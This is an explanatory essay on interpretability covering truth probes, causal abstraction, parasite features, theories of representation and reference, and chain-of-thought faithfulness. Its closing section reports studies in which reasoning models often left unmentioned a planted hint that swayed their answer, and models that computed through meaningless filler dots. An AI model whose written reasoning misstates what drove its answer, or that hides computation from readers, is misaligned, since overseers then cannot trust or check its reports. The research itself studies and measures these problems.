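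A single direction may also miss some of the information a model holds about truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single direction with a full linear probe on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 93.8% of the time with the single direction and 98.9% of the time with the probe. Guessing would give 50%.

Researchers set different standards for success on new kinds of sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on single statements, tests them on statements joined by "and" or "or", and counts any score above 0.5 as successful generalisation. Such a score shows that a probe detects something relevant, but catching false statements would require a much higher one.

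A test can also fail because of a flaw in the probe rather than in the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) points out that testing a probe on new material helps people who want to rely on the probe, but doesn't show how widely the model can apply its own knowledge. The model might handle "not" well in a way the probe can't detect. Newer probes largely handle negation, but their scores don't settle whether the state they read stands for truth or for something that usually accompanies it.

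### Swapping the middle of a sum

Causal abstraction is a stricter method than only reading a network's state. Researchers change the state and compare the resulting output with that of an algorithm they suspect the network implements.

Take a network that adds three numbers, and suppose it first adds a and b and then adds c:

s = a + b, output = s + c

On the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the network returns 15. On 1, 2 and 7, it returns 10, and s, the sum of the first two inputs, is 3. If we then run the network on 4, 5 and 6 again, but replace the state that is supposed to carry s with the corresponding state from the run on 1, 2 and 7, the output should be 3 + 6, which is 9.

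The network might instead add b and c first:

t = b + c, output = a + t

In the second run, t is 2 + 7, or 9. Inserting the state that carries t should give 4 + 9, which is 13. The two algorithms return the same answer for every ordinary sum, but they predict different results when someone swaps states. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for the swaps they tested.

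This test checks whether the network uses the information in a state as well as whether the information is there, since the inserted state has to affect the output in the right way. But it doesn't determine what the state stands for. Suppose the network stores one more than a + b and later subtracts the extra one. Swapping states would give the same outputs, although someone could now say that the state stands for 4 rather than 3. As with the AND/OR gate, the behaviour fits both labels. A researcher may prefer a + b because it is simpler, but that reason doesn't come from the swaps.

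### Thousands of explanations for one network

The choice extends beyond labels. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to search thoroughly and counted how many explanations of them passed the usual tests. They trained one of these networks to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Here are two ways to compute it:

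- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer 1 if the first is true and the second false.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms that always give the same answer but whose intermediate results stand for different things. By swapping states, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms perfectly to parts of the network, including matches for both.

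They also tried the opposite approach, choosing part of the network first and then looking for what it computes. They found 85 parts that could each compute "exclusive or" without the rest of the network. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

One node can have several interpretations, just as the gate with three bands of voltage was AND or OR depending on where an engineer drew the line. Suppose a node's activity is normally 0.5 when only one input is 1, but noise lowers it to 0.2. If a researcher counts activity above 0.3 as 1, she reads the node as "or", and the drop causes an error because the output should be 1. If she draws the line at 0.7 instead, she reads the node as "and", and the output is still 0, as it should be. Méloux and colleagues would have counted more interpretations if they had included those that merely swap 0 and 1.

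The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Increasing the two hidden layers from two nodes each to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 for the first approach and from 38 to 910,000 for the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect stopped being significant after four tasks.

These are toy networks, and the results may not carry over to language models. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size and realistic data don't remove the problem. They also argue against assuming that the simplest explanation is the right one. Simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubted that one extra node was enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

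### When any network fits any algorithm

The states in the sum example were easy to swap because each had its own place. In practice, a network may spread a quantity over many nodes, so researchers first recode the nodes' activity into new variables. They then swap one of those variables and convert the result back into node activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if any reversible recoding is allowed. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. Two of the assumptions do most of the work:

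1. Different inputs always leave the network in different states, so a recoding can identify the input from the state.
2. For every possible output, some state produces it.

In outline, a complicated enough recoding can identify the inputs, compute what the algorithm would return after the swap, and put the network into a state that returns the same thing, so the recoding itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

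Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complex recoding, untrained models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of swaps.

One reply is to allow only linear recodings, which combine the nodes' activity by weighted sums. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear recodings came close to a perfect match only after full training, when the model could do the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store what they use in a linear form. If some don't, researchers who allow only linear recodings will miss what those networks store, while those who drop the restriction have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins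 Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support by reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable in a non-linear form, although smaller networks have done so.

Another reply is to test the recoding on new material. The complex recoding did badly on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. This is a good reason to reject it, because an account of what a state stands for should work for Maria and Tom if it works for Juana and Kristi.

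### A match without a mechanism

Linear recodings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that correctly uses whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a node that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the model, so it can't affect what the model writes.

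A small calculation shows how a swap can make it look as if it does. Let g be the node's activity and n the activity that controls the verb, with the model writing "are" when n is above 0:

| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| The man's sentence with the woman's g + n | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

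The researcher has linearly recoded the two numbers as their sum and difference. Replacing only the sum changes n from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are". Inserting the sum from another sentence about a man changes nothing. She might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, even though her recoding created the connection.

Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. They report finding them with linear recodings in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. So passing a swapping test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

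Some researchers don't mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics objected that swaps can activate pathways that are normally inactive. The defenders replied partly that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is a fair answer if an engineer only wants to change what a model writes. But someone who wants to call a state mistaken needs more, because two explanations equally useful for control can disagree about whether there was a mistake, as they did for the node whose activity fell to 0.2.

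### What could make a state mistaken

For Lisp, Smith could appeal to what programmers took their numerals to stand for. Nobody has a prior understanding of what a language model's internal states stand for, so something else has to determine what they designate, if they designate anything. Candidates include the designers' intentions, causal links to the world, and what training selected for.

A state in a model might be active for most true statements and also for "Napoleon was unusually short for his time". Many people believe this, but he was about average height. Is the state's activation for that sentence an error?

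| What fixes the designation | What the state stands for | Mistaken about Napoleon? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intentions | Nothing, since nobody planned it | No verdict |
| Causal links | Perhaps what people often write | No |
| Training to predict text | What people are likely to write | No |
| Later training to give true answers | What is true | Yes |

Designers do have intentions about a model's output, and they can call a wrong answer about Napoleon a mistake. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct, rather than representing the world directly through language. On this view, an answer can be wrong because it doesn't belong to the class its makers wanted, but belonging to that class doesn't give each internal state a meaning of its own.

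Under a causal theory, the state has a meaning whether or not anyone intended one. This theory has the same problem that the typing mistake raised for Newell's definition. If a state designates whatever it depends on, then it also designates the misconception, because it depends on that too, and so it cannot be wrong.

Theories based on selection try to allow for error. Shea explains representation in terms of internal states that have useful relations to the world, such as correlation, and that help a system perform some function. Processes such as natural selection and learning can establish the function. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Similarly, a state could have the function of tracking truth even when it fails to.

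Harding uses Shea's theory as an example and points out a complication, which is that language models usually go through at least two kinds of training that reward different things. They are trained first to predict text and then to do what people want. A state that served the first kind of training may have taken on a new function in the second. It is also unclear whether the second always rewards truth. If the people rating answers share the misconception about Napoleon, they reward the model for repeating it, and the state may have been selected for tracking what raters accept.

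Philosophers who favour this approach also disagree about cases where the world changes after training. Suppose a state of the model correctly identified a country's president during training, and the country has since elected a new one, but the model still works as it did before. Harding counts such a case as a possible misrepresentation and notes that some theories of function would usually deny that it is one.

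### Do a language model's words refer?

The words a model writes are easier to interpret than its internal states, because people already use those words. But philosophers disagree about whether "Napoleon" in a model's answer refers to Napoleon or only appears to.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that meaning comes largely from how internal states relate to one another. On this view, a model could have much of the meaning of "emperor" if its state for that word were suitably related to those for "crown", "rule" and "empire". The theory explains how a system can understand words for things it has never encountered. But Fodor's objection to procedural semantics also applies, because relations between symbols don't by themselves connect the symbols to the world.

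In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen looked outside the model for what connects its words to things. They drew on the view, which Kripke defended, that a name refers to someone through the history of its use. A person who has heard of Napoleon only once, and knows almost nothing about him, can still ask who he was. She refers to him because she got the name from people who already used it for him. Models learn from text with the same kind of history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argued that this may be enough for the models' words to refer. A critic could reply that a parrot also gets its words from people, and that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do.

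Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière took a third position in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argued that to refer to something in the world, a model's internal state needs a suitable causal link to the world and a history in which training selected the state for carrying information about it. Training on people's preferences can provide such a history, for example when it rewards factually correct answers. On this account, a model could refer to things without a camera or a body, but training on text prediction alone wouldn't guarantee reference.

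These theories give different reasons for saying that a model is wrong about Napoleon. Mandelkern and Linzen's is the simplest for judging a written answer. If the model's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon, then its sentence "Napoleon was unusually short" is false, whatever is happening inside the model. But this doesn't show what any internal state stands for. A person can also say something false without having a false belief, for example by reading out a sentence in a language she doesn't know.

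### From concepts to beliefs

Even if people agreed on what each internal state means, they might not learn what they most want to know, which is how the model is using those states. If a model's states for "Napoleon" and "short" are both active, it could be treating the claim that he was short as true, treating it as a common mistake, or preparing a joke about it.

David Chalmers made this problem central in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that Napoleon was short. Chalmers wanted researchers to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, including what it believes, what it wants and how probable it thinks something is. As a long-term goal, he proposed thought logging, or recording a system's most important attitudes over time. He thought existing methods, including probes, gave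 only part of what such a log would need.

A log of the network's beliefs would make some mistakes easier to identify. If an entry recorded a belief that the safe is unlocked, someone could check the safe. But whoever built the log would need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief with that content. Without one, she could not know whether the network had the beliefs recorded in the log.

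### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can help explain what they do. GPT-5.2's reasoning, for example, showed that it had recalled the "edit_only" parameter from a later version of the software. But the text may not amount to such a log, because the ordinary meaning of its words can fail to match their effect on what the model writes next. Smith found a similar mismatch in Lisp.

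Suppose a model answers a biology question and explains its answer by saying that the heart has four chambers. That statement can be true even if it isn't why the model chose its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it mentioned using the hint in its reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures may not apply to later ones.

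The test measures only one kind of unfaithfulness, and the researchers could run it because they had planted the hint themselves. When a model answers an ordinary question, nobody knows in advance which causes of the answer its reasoning should include.

Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and checked whether its final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have depended on the altered step, or it may have detected the mistake and ignored it.

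Even when an answer depends on the text, it may not depend on the words' ordinary meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to write rows of dots before answering. With the dots, the models solved two kinds of problem that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots gave the models extra steps to calculate, although a reader could learn nothing from the dots themselves. The models needed special training to use the dots, so this doesn't show that ordinary written reasoning works the same way.
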